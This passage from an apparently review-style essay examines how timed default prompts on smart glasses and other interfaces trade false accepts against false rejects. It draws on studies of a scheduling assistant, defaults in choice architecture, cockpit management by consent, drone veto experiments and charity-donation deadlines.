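Participants played a game in which they had to select the flying robot showing a "C" among others showing an "O". They earned 5 to 20 points for a correct selection, depending on speed, and lost 21 for a wrong one. They could select a robot by looking at it for 0.4 seconds, by keeping both their gaze and head pointed at it for 0.3 seconds, or by looking at it and nodding. With each method, they played five pairs of 30-second rounds. The error prevention system was on in one round of each pair, and the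 order was random.

The system examined the speed of the player's eye movements from about 200 milliseconds before each selection to 200 milliseconds after. Severitt and colleagues had trained a neural network to reconstruct the eye movements that accompany correct selections. If the network reconstructed a new movement poorly, the system treated the selection as a mistake. This resembles Default Accept with a response window of a fifth of a second, except that the player doesn't need to press anything. Eye movements often show confusion or correction around a mistaken selection, and the system treats these signs as the objection.

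The system reduced wrong selections by up to 95% for the two methods that didn't use nodding. The results for nodding were less consistent and varied from person to person. Most participants liked the system.

This protection also caused some false rejects. Severitt and colleagues set the threshold at a level that 5% of the correct selections in their training data exceeded, so the system would have blocked those selections. That rate seems reasonable in a game where a wrong selection loses more than a correct one can gain. It might be too high for a camera pointed at a firework, where a false reject could mean missing the shot.

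The experiment did not compare No Default, Default Accept and Default Reject, but its method would suit such a comparison. Participants could wear a headset and be told which moments to photograph. Researchers could count the unwanted and missing pictures under each design, then ask participants to rank the designs. Severitt and colleagues also asked players after each pair of rounds which round had included the error prevention system. Researchers could ask a similar question about defaults to check whether participants had understood what would happen if they did not answer.

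### Later work on headsets and smart glasses

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of Lin and colleagues' comparison or a direct follow-up to it. The closest later work concerns how a system should ask its question. *Sensible Agent* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an augmented reality assistant that offers help without being asked. It chooses what to suggest and how to communicate based on information such as background noise and whether the user's hands are free. In a quiet café, for example, a user can reply with a small hand or head movement instead of speaking.

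To design the assistant, Lee and colleagues first held a workshop with 12 people from Google, who described 45 situations in which they would want its help. Nine participants said they were tired of repeating the same commands during routine activities. One wanted the assistant to learn to suggest Spotify when they got on the bus. Six mentioned public or socially awkward places where they would rather not talk to a device.

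Another 40 people then gave their preferences in 960 variations of everyday situations. Their preferences depended on how urgent the matter was, how noisy or crowded the place was, whether other people were present and how familiar the task was. In loud or crowded places, people preferred a discreet visual summary to speech, but they were more willing to accept spoken prompts when alone and focused. This supports Lin and colleagues' broader finding that the same person may want different treatment in different places. It doesn't show which default people would want, because Lee and colleagues varied the suggestion and how it was communicated, but didn't address what should happen if the user stayed silent.

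Ten people also tried the assistant in a headset. They found it less effort to use than a conventional voice assistant and preferred it. With the voice assistant, they had to think of a request and say it aloud, whereas the headset assistant proposed an action and needed only a brief reply. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of an easier reply from the benefit of not having to think of the request.

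Even so, an easier reply could change how people rank the defaults. If users could accept a photo by nodding, the extra answers under No Default would be less of a burden. Lee and colleagues also cite research showing that a pinch takes much longer when the user is walking, and people carrying something may not be able to pinch at all. A countdown that is long enough for a participant standing in a virtual wedding could be too short for a guest at a real one who is walking with a drink in each hand.

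Some designers have instead combined immediate action with questions. *Say It or Grab It?* (2026) presents ConverseMR, a mixed reality system that lets people rearrange its interface by talking to it. When its confidence is above 80%, the system makes the change immediately, describes it in speech and text, and lets the user undo it at any time. If its confidence is lower or the command is ambiguous, it asks a question first.

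The developers of ConverseMR considered unwanted changes harmful because a misplaced window can block the user's view of a real task, but they still chose not to ask for confirmation every time. By Horvitz's reasoning, a threshold of 80% implies that asking prevents four times as much harm when the user doesn't want the change as it causes when the user does. An undo button makes this design easier to defend because users can quickly remove an unwanted window. The design would work less well for email, the task in which the survey's respondents were most opposed to acting when the user doesn't respond.

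*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a paper on smart glasses, argues that whether a user needs to confirm, dismiss, override or undo depends on whether the glasses are giving information, giving directions or triggering an action. A wearer can ignore an unhelpful fact, but may need to stop a message before the glasses send it. The paper recommends measuring how much of a burden confirmations are, how often users override the system, and how well they complete the task after a correction.

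In November 2026, *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, a review of the field, still called for studies of whether wearers can notice, correct, cancel and recover from mistaken help while carrying on with what they were doing. It also warns against treating every dismissed suggestion as a sign of a lasting preference, or every accepted one as proof that it helped. It recommends letting wearers adjust how much initiative the assistant takes, since someone learning a task may welcome detailed guidance that they would later find intrusive. An adjustable default would also suit the large minority in Lin and colleagues' survey who disagreed with the most popular choice.

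## Do users mind false accepts more than false rejects?

If people generally minded one of the two errors more, a designer could choose a default that avoids it. Research on gestures suggests that false accepts are worse, while a study of a scheduling assistant found that people were happier with a version that made more false positives. The time and effort it takes to correct an error could explain much of this difference.

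### Evidence that false accepts are worse

*False Positives vs. False Negatives* (Lafreniere, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) studied how recovery time and mental effort affect which input error people prefer. Lin and colleagues report that people give more weight to false accepts, and their own results agree. The two papers are not fully independent, because Ben Lafreniere worked on both.

Katsuragawa and colleagues similarly argue that a recogniser for commands given by moving a phone should lean towards false rejects, because an unwanted action causes the user more trouble than a missed one. After a false reject, the phone is in the same state as before and the user can repeat the gesture. A false accept requires the user to notice that something has happened, work out what it was, reverse it and return to the original task. Someone who made a stray movement wasn't expecting a response, so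 they may take a while to notice the error.

Suppose that repeating a missed gesture takes two seconds and reversing an unwanted command takes eight. If time is the only harm, Horvitz's rule for a system that can't ask is that the phone should act only when it is at least 8/(8 + 2), or 80%, confident. If the designer adds an undo button that reduces the eight seconds to two, the threshold falls to 50%. A designer can therefore change the balance between the errors through the interface, without improving the recogniser.

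Even with gestures, people don't always prefer false rejects to false accepts. In Lin and colleagues' survey, most people chose Default Accept for the two photo scenarios where an unwanted picture would do little harm.

### A scheduling assistant with the opposite result

The results of *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) contradicted the belief that users are happier with a system that avoids false positives. Many designers hold this belief, since a missed opportunity to help is less visible than a wrong suggestion, and Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett had expected to confirm it.

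They built a copy of the web version of Outlook and filled it with publicly available emails from the energy company Enron. An assistant highlighted sentences that seemed to request a meeting. Clicking a highlight opened a box that offered to add the meeting to the calendar, with the date and time already filled in. If the assistant missed a request, the user had to find it in the text and enter the details by hand.

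In pretests, people expected the assistant to be about 75% accurate. Kocielnik and colleagues set its accuracy at 50% because they also wanted to test ways of preparing people for a disappointing system. They made two versions, each of which got 10 of 20 emails right.

| | More needless highlights | More missed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
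| Needless highlights (false positives) | 8 | 2 |
| Missed requests (false negatives) | 2 | 8 |
| Share of highlights that were correct | 38.5% | 71.4% |
| Share of requests that were highlighted | 71.4% | 38.5% |

The researchers recruited 400 people through an internal crowdsourcing platform and analysed the answers of the 325 who passed attention checks. Each participant went through the 20 emails with one version of the assistant, then rated how well it worked. They also rated five aspects of acceptance on a seven-point scale: whether they would use the assistant, whether they would recommend it, and how helpful, productive and annoying it was.

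The 158 people whose assistant made more needless highlights gave it an average acceptance score of 5.65, compared with 5.12 from the 167 people whose assistant missed more requests. They also rated its accuracy higher, with an average of 7.09 compared with 5.75 on a scale where each point stood for ten percentage points. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores typically vary) for acceptance and 0.6 for perceived accuracy. These effects are moderate, and many people would still have the opposite reaction. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random user of the version with more needless highlights would give a higher acceptance score than a random user of the other version about 61% of the time.

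### Two problems with the comparison

Judging by the numbers in the table, the two groups had different amounts of work. The version with more needless highlights had seven real meeting requests among its 20 emails (five found and two missed), while the version that missed more requests had 13. People using the second version therefore had more meetings to schedule, and had to enter eight of them by hand instead of two. Some of their dissatisfaction may have come from scheduling more meetings, which would have been tiring even with a perfect assistant.

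The question about accuracy is also ambiguous. Its scale ran from never to always correctly detecting meetings, which participants could reasonably take to mean the share of real requests that the assistant found. That share was 71.4% in one version and 38.5% in the other. On that reading, participants were right to rate the first version higher, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that they overlooked its needless highlights.

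The acceptance scores don't depend on the wording of the accuracy question, so they are better evidence about which version people liked. But they don't show whether people disliked missed requests or disliked scheduling more meetings. A cleaner experiment would give both groups the same inbox and change only what the assistant highlighted. With ten real requests and ten other emails, one version could miss two requests and highlight eight emails needlessly, while the other could miss eight requests and highlight two emails needlessly. Both would be 50% accurate.

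### A needless highlight is not an unwanted action

A needless highlight, which Kocielnik and colleagues call a false positive, is closer to an unnecessary question than to a false accept as defined earlier, because the calendar doesn't change until the user clicks. A missed request is a failure to offer help. Unlike the research on gestures, which is about when a system should carry out a command, this experiment is therefore about when a system should offer help.

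The same person can mind false accepts more for one action and false rejects more for another. In the wedding example from Horvitz's rule, the guest would rather have the glasses miss a photo than take an unwanted one. But the guest would also rather answer a needless question than have the glasses fail to ask. Asking a guest who did not want a photo lowered utility by 0.2 compared with doing nothing, while failing to ask a guest who did want one lowered it by 0.45, from 0.85 to 0.4.

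The gesture and scheduling results are therefore compatible. The scheduling study supports a low threshold for highlighting a possible request, but it doesn't support adding meetings to a calendar when the user doesn't object. It provides little evidence for choosing between Default Accept and Default Reject, because both versions of the assistant left the calendar unchanged if the user did nothing.

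### How recovery cost could explain the results

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that people preferred the version with more needless highlights because those errors were easier to recover from. A user could read a highlighted sentence, see that it wasn't a request and move on. When a request was missed, the user had to read more carefully and type in the meeting details.

Let *f* be the time that a needless highlight costs and *m* the time that a missed request costs. The total recovery time for the 20 emails is then:

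- 8*f* + 2*m* for the version with more needless highlights
- 2*f* + 8*m* for the version with more missed requests

The difference in recovery time is 6(*f* − *m*), so the version with more needless highlights saves time whenever *m* is greater than *f*. Suppose, for example, that ignoring a needless highlight takes two seconds (*f*) and scheduling a missed meeting takes 20 (*m*). Recovery would take 56 seconds with the version that has more needless highlights and 164 seconds with the other.

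Now suppose the assistant adds each meeting it detects to the calendar automatically, and finding and deleting an unwanted entry takes 30 seconds. The user would then spend 280 seconds recovering from errors with the version that has more false positives, and 220 seconds with the other. The classifier would make the same errors as before, but the version that missed more requests would now be better. If an unwanted entry also sent an invitation to a colleague, the user might have to apologise.

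This explanation fits the evidence from gestures, where repeating a command is usually easier than reversing one. It also fits Lin and colleagues' finding that people accepted a default photo more readily than a default email. However, it is Kocielnik and colleagues' interpretation of their result. Their experiment doesn't test it, because they didn't vary how hard it was to recover from errors or compare how long people took to recover from each type.

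A direct test would keep the errors the same and change only the effort needed to correct them. For example, one group could enter meetings the software missed by hand, while another could select the relevant sentence and have the software fill in the details. If the effort of correcting errors is the main reason for people's preferences, the second group should mind missed requests much less.

Kocielnik and colleagues expect their result to apply to other systems where the user makes the final decision and can easily ignore wrong suggestions, such as suggested email replies and search autocomplete. They also include autocorrect, which seems a poor fit because it usually changes a word without the user's approval. For critical uses such as cancer screening, they argue that the consequences of each error matter more than the workload.

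Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether people will accept a system. A home energy monitor that identifies 90% of appliances correctly but keeps confusing the heater with the fridge might still be useless to someone trying to explain a high bill.

### Errors that people don't notice

Users can recover from an error only after they notice it. Participants in the scheduling study had to deal with every email, so they had a good chance of spotting requests the assistant missed. In a real inbox, someone who trusts the highlights may only skim the other messages. They could miss a request and feel no annoyance until a colleague asks why they weren't at the meeting.

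A false reject can be harmful and still produce few complaints. Kocielnik and colleagues note that a film recommender's users may never learn about a good film it failed to suggest, but will see every bad suggestion. Their ratings and complaints would make false accepts seem like the main problem, even if false rejects did more harm.

Whether people notice a mistake also depends on their ability. A good speller will probably see one that a spell-checker has missed and can fix it in a second, but a poor speller may send the message without noticing it.

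Hand gestures are different because someone who pinches to take a photo and hears no shutter knows at once that the gesture failed. This makes false rejects easier to correct, which gives designers of gesture systems another reason to prefer them to false accepts.

### Needless suggestions also take time

Ignoring a needless suggestion takes some effort, though perhaps not much. *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016) tested phone keyboards that suggested words always, never or only when a suggestion was likely enough to be right. When suggestions appeared more readily, people needed fewer keyboard actions and liked the keyboard better, but they took longer on average to enter text. They had to look at each suggestion and decide whether to use it.

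This suggests that people don't simply prefer whatever saves them time. The typists preferred an interface that slowed them down, perhaps because a saved keystroke is easier to notice than a fraction of a second spent reading a suggestion. The participants in the scheduling study may also have underestimated how much time needless highlights took. Their acceptance scores measure which assistant they liked, so a designer would need to time them to find out which one helped them finish sooner.

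Needless marks can also make people less accurate. *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (2024) measured how well people performed a task using images in which software had drawn boxes around objects. In one condition, the researchers doubled the number of boxes by adding wrong ones in random places. In another, they removed half of the correct boxes.

The average error was 2.52 with the extra boxes and 2.22 with the missing ones, both significantly worse than with correct boxes. The extra boxes also slowed people down, to an average of 21.9 seconds per image, while the missing boxes didn't significantly change response time. People apparently spent time checking the false boxes but didn't spend much longer searching for objects without one.

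For an image with ten objects, the researchers added ten wrong boxes in one condition but removed only five correct ones in the other. Because the first condition had twice as many errors, the experiment doesn't show that one extra box does more harm than one missing box. It does show that wrong suggestions hinder people even when the software takes no action.

A highlight in an email may be easier to dismiss than a box in a crowded image, because people can usually judge it by reading a single sentence. But reading the highlights takes more effort in total as they become more frequent. In the version of the scheduling assistant with more needless highlights, people had to check 13 highlights to find five requests. Someone with 200 emails a day might find that ratio much more tiring than a participant with 20.

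### Control and expectations

People's reactions also depend on what they expect and how much control they feel they have. Kocielnik and colleagues tested three ways to prepare people before they used the assistant. The first was a gauge that showed the assistant's accuracy as 50%. The second explained, with examples, how it recognised requests. The third was a slider that let users choose between fewer detections, which risked missed requests, and more detections, which risked needless highlights.

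In a first study of these techniques, the researchers recruited 150 people and excluded 34 who failed an attention check. People who saw the slider rated their feeling of control at 5.62 out of 7, compared with 4.67 for those who didn't, and 87% moved it from its starting position. The slider always appeared alongside the accuracy gauge, the explanation or both. The gauge lowered people's expectations, as intended, but also slightly reduced their feeling of control.

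The second study, with the 325 participants described above, tested the slider on its own. Among people whose assistant missed more requests, acceptance fell after the task by 0.81 points if they had received no preparation, but by only 0.17 points if they had used the slider. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups contained just 23 and 18 people. The slider had no significant effect on people whose assistant made more needless highlights, perhaps because that assistant disappointed people less even without the slider.

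Participants used the version that the researchers had assigned to them, so the slider seems to have changed how they felt about the errors without changing the errors themselves. This may be because the slider gave them a feeling of control, or because its label warned them that the assistant might miss some requests. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons, and the slider did not do significantly better than the gauge or the explanation.

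Lin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which control increased satisfaction even when accuracy was low. This matches the reasons that people in their survey gave for liking No Default. A slider offers a different kind of control because the user sets a general policy in advance instead of answering a question about each case. Someone who moves the slider towards more detections can still be annoyed by a needless highlight.

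The effect of preparation also suggests that the effort of recovering from errors isn't the whole explanation. The table below shows how acceptance changed from before the task to after it. The prepared group consists of people who saw exactly one of the three techniques.

| | More needless highlights | More missed requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | −0.05 | −0.82 | 0.77 |
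| One technique | −0.09 | −0.29 | 0.20 |

Participants took the same steps to enter a missed meeting whether or not they had seen a gauge or a slider. Yet the gap between the two versions was only about a quarter as large among prepared participants as among unprepared ones. The effort of fixing an error may determine which error people mind more, while their expectations affect how strongly they react to it. The unprepared groups had only 21 and 23 people, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

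This suggests that a product with a timed default should tell people beforehand which error it is likely to make. A camera could explain that it will sometimes miss a photo to avoid taking unwanted ones. People might then be more tolerant of missed photos, although the warning wouldn't recover a photo they needed. In the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, preparation made the assistant more acceptable, but people who had seen one of the techniques did not differ significantly in task accuracy or completion time from people who had not.

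### Judging errors before and after they happen

People's answers may also depend on whether an error has already happened. UCLA Anderson Review describes six experiments by Eitan Rude and Franklin Shaddy, with 3,484 US adults, on whether people consider it more important to prevent a mistake or to fix it afterwards. The experiments concerned systems that punish or reward people.

A false positive in punishment means punishing someone who doesn't deserve it, and a false negative means letting a wrongdoer go unpunished. Participants thought it was more important to prevent false negatives than to fix them, but more important to fix false positives than to prevent them. They were therefore more willing to accept wrongful punishments as a result of a strict policy before any had occurred than afterwards. With rewards, they instead cared more about preventing undeserved rewards than about fixing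 them, and more about fixing cases where a deserving person had missed out than about preventing them.

One possible reason is that an error is easier to imagine after it has happened. For example, once an insurer that charges unsafe drivers more has made some mistakes, most people can easily picture themselves as a careful driver who was charged more, but are less likely to picture themselves as a dangerous driver who wasn't.

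An unwanted photo or a missed calendar entry is neither a punishment nor a reward, so these experiments can't predict which input error people will mind more after using a device. But they are a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people to imagine errors. Someone choosing a default for their glasses before a wedding may think mainly about the embarrassment of an unwanted shutter sound, but afterwards may care more about not having a picture of the first dance.

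Kocielnik and colleagues measured acceptance before and after people used the assistant, so their results don't rely only on what people imagined. But each participant used only one version, and nobody had to say which error was worse. A study of timed defaults could ask people that question before they use a device, let them experience both errors with real consequences, and then ask again.

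## What happens when the user does not respond in time?

Under Default Accept, silence counts as a yes, and under Default Reject it counts as a no. Either interpretation can be wrong, because people stay silent for reasons unrelated to what they want.

### Why silence is weak evidence of agreement

A wedding guest who ignores the prompt "Take a Photo?" may be content with the default. But the guest may also have missed the prompt, been too busy to answer, misread it or run out of time. In any of these cases, default accept can cause a false accept, and default reject can cause a false reject.

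| Reason for silence | False accept under Default Accept | False reject under Default Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice | A guest who was only reaching for a drink is watching the couple, and the shutter sounds | A guest who wanted a photo assumes the gesture worked, and there is no picture |
| Busy | A guest with a glass in each hand can't press reject | The same guest can't press accept |
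| Misread the prompt | The guest thinks the filling bar means the photo is being cancelled | The guest thinks the filling bar means the photo is being taken |
| Ran out of time | The bar fills as the guest reaches for reject | The bar fills as the guest reaches for accept |

How much silence reveals depends on how often people on each side stay silent. Let *a* be the share of people who stay silent when they want the photo, and *b* the share who stay silent when they don't. If the system's confidence before the prompt was *p*, the probability that a silent user wants the photo is:

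*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

The table below uses the earlier confidence of 0.6 with invented response rates.

| Design | Silent when photo wanted (*a*) | Silent when photo unwanted (*b*) | Probability that a silent user wants the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default Accept, most objections arrive in time | 90% | 25% | 0.84 |
| Default Accept, few objections arrive in time | 90% | 75% | 0.64 |
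| Default Reject, most acceptances arrive in time | 25% | 90% | 0.29 |

Silence under Default Accept is good evidence of agreement only if people who disagree usually manage to object. If nobody notices the prompt, the chance of silence is 100% whether or not the user wants the photo. The probability that they want it therefore stays at 0.6, and the timer only adds a delay. A system that recorded every expired timer as a wanted photo would then become overconfident.

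### How strongly defaults affect choices

Most research on defaults concerns forms and purchases, such as whether more employees join a pension plan when they are enrolled unless they opt out. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in the yes-or-no choices.

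Such a difference means that the outcome depended on the default for at least 27 people in 100. If all of them had a settled preference, each would have got the wrong result under one of the two defaults, so false accepts under the opt-out form and false rejects under the opt-in form would add up to at least 27 per 100 people. The average doesn't show how those errors divide between the two forms, because the studies usually recorded only what people ended up with, not what they wanted.

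The effect also varied enormously. Forty-six of the 58 results were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significant in the opposite direction. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three proposed causes:

- **Endorsement:** people take the default as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice.
- **Ease:** keeping the default takes less effort than changing it.
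- **Endowment:** people treat the default as what they already have, and judge the alternatives by what they would lose.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would trigger each cause. Defaults had larger effects where endorsement or endowment seemed to play a role, but ease made no significant difference. This doesn't show that effort is unimportant because, as Jachimowicz and colleagues point out, few of the studies varied it much, whereas real policies sometimes do. For instance, Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, and later required a notarised statement.

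### The dispute over publication bias

Journals may be more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which would inflate the average. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. When they added estimates for eight missing results, the average rose to 0.80. They warn, though, that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

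A later dispute covered nudges in general, meaning changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues estimated their average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) and reduced the average to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, this estimate was 0.23, and the data favoured an effect over no effect by about three to one.

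Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the assumption behind that correction, which is that the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the observed effects were positive, a bell curve centred near zero fits only if researchers left a large number of negative results unpublished. The same data would also fit a lopsided curve, in which most nudges have small effects and a few have large ones, so the data alone cannot show which curve is right.

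Maier and colleagues have narrowed their claim. In the *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, they explain that they did not show that all nudges fail, and that in hindsight they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in the title. The dispute is a reason to distrust any single average for the effect of defaults. A designer who assumed that a default would change 27 outcomes in every 100 could be far off in either direction.

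### From enrolment forms to short prompts

Someone filling in a pension enrolment form is already looking at it and usually has minutes or days to decide. A person wearing smart glasses may never see a prompt that lasts a few seconds. Keeping a pension default could therefore reflect a considered choice or long procrastination, while not answering a headset prompt often means the user didn't notice it or couldn't respond in time.

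The causes may also differ in importance. An employer's default can look like financial advice, but few people would take a countdown as advice to photograph a wedding. The endowment effect seems weaker too, because the user hasn't had the photo long enough to feel its loss. Effort probably matters more, because the user has to find a button, point at it and pinch before the bar fills. An employee also makes the pension decision once, whereas a headset user might face the same choice several times a day.

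A starting point can influence even people who do answer, as shown by a survey that Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch describe in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* About 4,000 people each considered one of four decisions, such as a bank loan or a traffic fine. Each respondent started with a randomly assigned human or algorithm as the decision-maker, received some facts about both, and said whether they wanted to switch.

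Of those who started with the algorithm, 62% kept it, while 42% of those who started with the human switched to the algorithm. The random starting point therefore changed the share choosing the algorithm by 20 percentage points. The starting point mattered less when one option was clearly more accurate. Among people who started with an error-prone human and could switch to an accurate algorithm, 72% did.

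Everyone in this survey had to say whether they wanted to stay or switch, so none of the 20 points came from people who missed a deadline. Ignored prompts would add to this effect. Respondents were also choosing who should decide, not whether an AI system should carry out a particular action.

### Consent and exception in cockpits

Aviation researchers have studied a closer parallel for decades. Under management by consent, an automated system acts only if the operator agrees. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects. These are levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's well-known ten-level scale of automation. Level 6 is Default Accept, because the operator has a limited time to veto the action before the system carries it out. Management by consent corresponds to No Default if the proposal stays open, and to Default Reject if it expires.

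Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies*. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. People in Lin and colleagues' survey also gave control as a reason for preferring No Default.

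Heavy workload makes pilots want to let the automation proceed, but it also makes it harder for them to notice an action that needs stopping. The timely correction rate is therefore likely to be lowest when people most want a default that depends on it. Of the pilots surveyed, 78% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

### Consent and exception with drones

*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, summarises two experiments by Ruff and colleagues in which one person supervised up to four simulated drones. Management by consent had clear advantages over manual control. In the first experiment, it also gave operators the best performance and the best awareness of the situation, but the second found no such difference. The results for management by exception were mixed.

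Cummings and Mitchell ran a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four drones on a mission to destroy a set of targets. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At the lower three levels, the operator armed and fired every weapon. At the highest level, the software did both, but first displayed a box that gave the operator up to 30 seconds to veto the action.

Commanders sometimes removed a target from the plan and announced this in a chat window. With the veto box, a drone fired if the operator did nothing, so the operator had to remember the message and connect it with a box that appeared later beside one of four drones.

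The operators destroyed seven wrong targets in the busier of two sessions and one in the calmer session. People with the veto box made more of these errors than people at the two middle levels. Cummings and Mitchell interpret this as automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer's decision without looking for evidence against it. But the differences between levels were not statistically significant, and people at the most basic level also made more errors than those in the middle, even though they fired every weapon themselves.

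The fairest comparison is between the highest level and the second lowest, because both showed the schedule as the same coloured timeline. The main difference was that at the highest level, the software fired unless somebody objected. The group with this veto made more errors, as one would expect if people sometimes failed to object, but each group had only three people.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives a fuller account of the same experiment. Management by exception produced the best results on several measures, but also the most cases of a drone destroying a friendly target. People with the veto box also seemed to understand current events slightly better than the others, although the difference was only marginally significant. An operator who doesn't have to fire each weapon has more time for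 everything else, so a default can improve average performance while making a rare and serious error more common.

The report also measured how long drones had to wait for their operators. Most of the waiting occurred because the operator didn't realise that a drone needed attention, and less of it because the operator was busy with another drone. One overloaded operator left a drone circling a target for nearly five minutes before noticing that it had stopped following its plan. If the same is true of people who don't respond to a prompt on their glasses, making the prompt easier to notice could prevent more errors than making it quicker to answer.

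### Approving without checking

Requiring consent doesn't guarantee that the user has understood the question. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the automated systems were about to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots could refuse the proposed action, but they often failed to notice the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially when they had little time.

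Pilots were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2001) explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that this is because pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the instruments that would confirm what they expect, instead of scanning all of them. On some aircraft, for example, changing the landing runway also deletes the altitude limits already entered for the descent. A pilot who checks only that the new runway is correct won't notice that the limits are gone.

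The same could happen with smart glasses. Suppose the wearer accepts a photo and the software also posts it to a shared album. The prompt seems right because the wearer wanted the photo, but by accepting it they also approve the unwanted post. No Default does not protect against this kind of false accept because the user answered.

These errors arose from poor understanding. Olson and Sarter did not test whether they became more common with repetition, but repetition could make them worse. People tend to pay less attention to something the more often it appears, an effect called habituation. They also have a practical reason to stop reading prompts if the system is usually right. Suppose that reading a prompt takes three seconds and undoing an unwanted action takes 30. At a confidence of 0.6, reading prevents up to 12 seconds of work on average (40% of 30), which is more than the time it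 takes. At 0.95, it prevents at most 1.5 seconds, so a user would save time on average by approving every prompt without reading it.

That policy stops working when one action is far more harmful than the others. An email to the wrong person may take much more than 30 seconds to put right, but someone who has approved 50 harmless prompts in a row may approve it by reflex. Frequent approval requests are common with AI agents, and a later section covers how often people grant them.

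The calculation is a reason to ask less often, and only when the answer is really in doubt or a mistake would be serious, as under Horvitz's rule. The content of the prompt also seems to matter. Olson and Sarter blame the pilots' difficulties on poor feedback from the automation and on how hard it was to predict what it would do next. A prompt that listed everything the system was about to do, with anything the user hadn't requested at the top, would address both.

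The information also has to be easy to find. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that missed conflicts were associated with high trust in air traffic control but also with low trust in the automation. Warning people not to trust a system may therefore not help them catch its mistakes.

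### How long should the response window be?

No study appears to have varied the length of the timer for the three designs. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on charity donations. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) awarded people an extra ten cents and asked whether they would give it to a charity, with one option already selected. In three of the experiments, some people had two seconds to change the selection and others had as long as they liked. The two-second version resembles Default Accept when "donate" is preselected and Default Reject when "don't donate" is.

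| Share who donated | Two seconds, "donate" selected | Two seconds, "don't donate" selected | No limit, "donate" selected | No limit, "don't donate" selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment (119 people) | 73% | 31% | 50% | 57% |
| Third experiment (222 people) | 86% | 32% | 74% | 57% |
| Fourth experiment (637 people) | 86% | about 30% | 66% | 64% |
| All experiments and pilots combined | 78% | 33% | 61% | 51% |

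In the combined results, the default changed the donation rate by 45 percentage points when people had two seconds and by 10 points when they had more time. Many people with the two-second limit probably ran out of time. In the third experiment, they took an average of 2.0 seconds, so a large share must have used all or nearly all of the time they had. If people had kept the default only because they didn't care about ten cents, they should have kept it just as often without a limit.

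These figures allow a rough estimate of the timely correction rate. Without a tight time limit, an average of about 56% of people donated, which can serve as an estimate of how many wanted to. Out of 100 people, then, 56 wanted to donate and 44 didn't. With two seconds and "donate" selected, 78 donated, so at least 22 of the 44 who didn't want to donate failed to object in time, and the correction rate was at most 50%. With two seconds and "don't donate" selected, only 33 donated, so at most 33 of the 56 who wanted to donate (59%) did so in time, which means two seconds was too short for either default to work well.

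A headset user might do better or worse than the participants, who had read about the charity on the previous page, knew which option would be selected and had written down how the choice worked. A wedding guest surprised by a prompt might do worse without that preparation, while a guest who has just made the photo gesture might do better because they have already decided.

The first experiment, which had no time limit, offers limited evidence about slightly longer windows. White and colleagues recorded how long 122 people took to decide. The default to donate increased donations among those who answered in less than 1.6 seconds and reduced them among those who took more than 3.9 seconds. People who decide quickly may differ from others in many ways, so these figures are not a recommended range. Decision time made no difference in two earlier studies of defaults that White and colleagues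 cite, on light bulbs and hotel amenities, but even the fast deciders in those studies took about 20 seconds or more. Extra time may therefore matter most in the first few seconds.

Knowing about the deadline also reduced the default's effect. In the fourth experiment, the default changed the donation rate by 46 percentage points among people who were told about the two-second limit and by 65 points among people who had the limit but were not told. This supports showing users a progress bar, as Lin and colleagues' prototypes do.

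A longer timer mainly helps people who have noticed the prompt, understood it and started to respond. It helps people much less if they have misread the question or don't know there is anything to object to. The drone operators had up to 30 seconds to veto each shot, 15 times as long as the donors had, and some still let the software destroy the wrong target.

A longer timer causes more delay under Default Accept than under Default Reject. Under Default Accept, everyone who agrees silently has to wait for the timer to end. Under Default Reject, people who want the photo can press accept as soon as they see the prompt, and those who don't want it have nothing to wait for. The main drawback there is that the prompt stays in view longer. Designers could therefore give Default Reject a longer timer than Default Accept, or vary the timer with the situation, as LookOut did when it waited longer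 for users who seemed likely to want help.

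## What do speech systems and keyboards show about confirmation?

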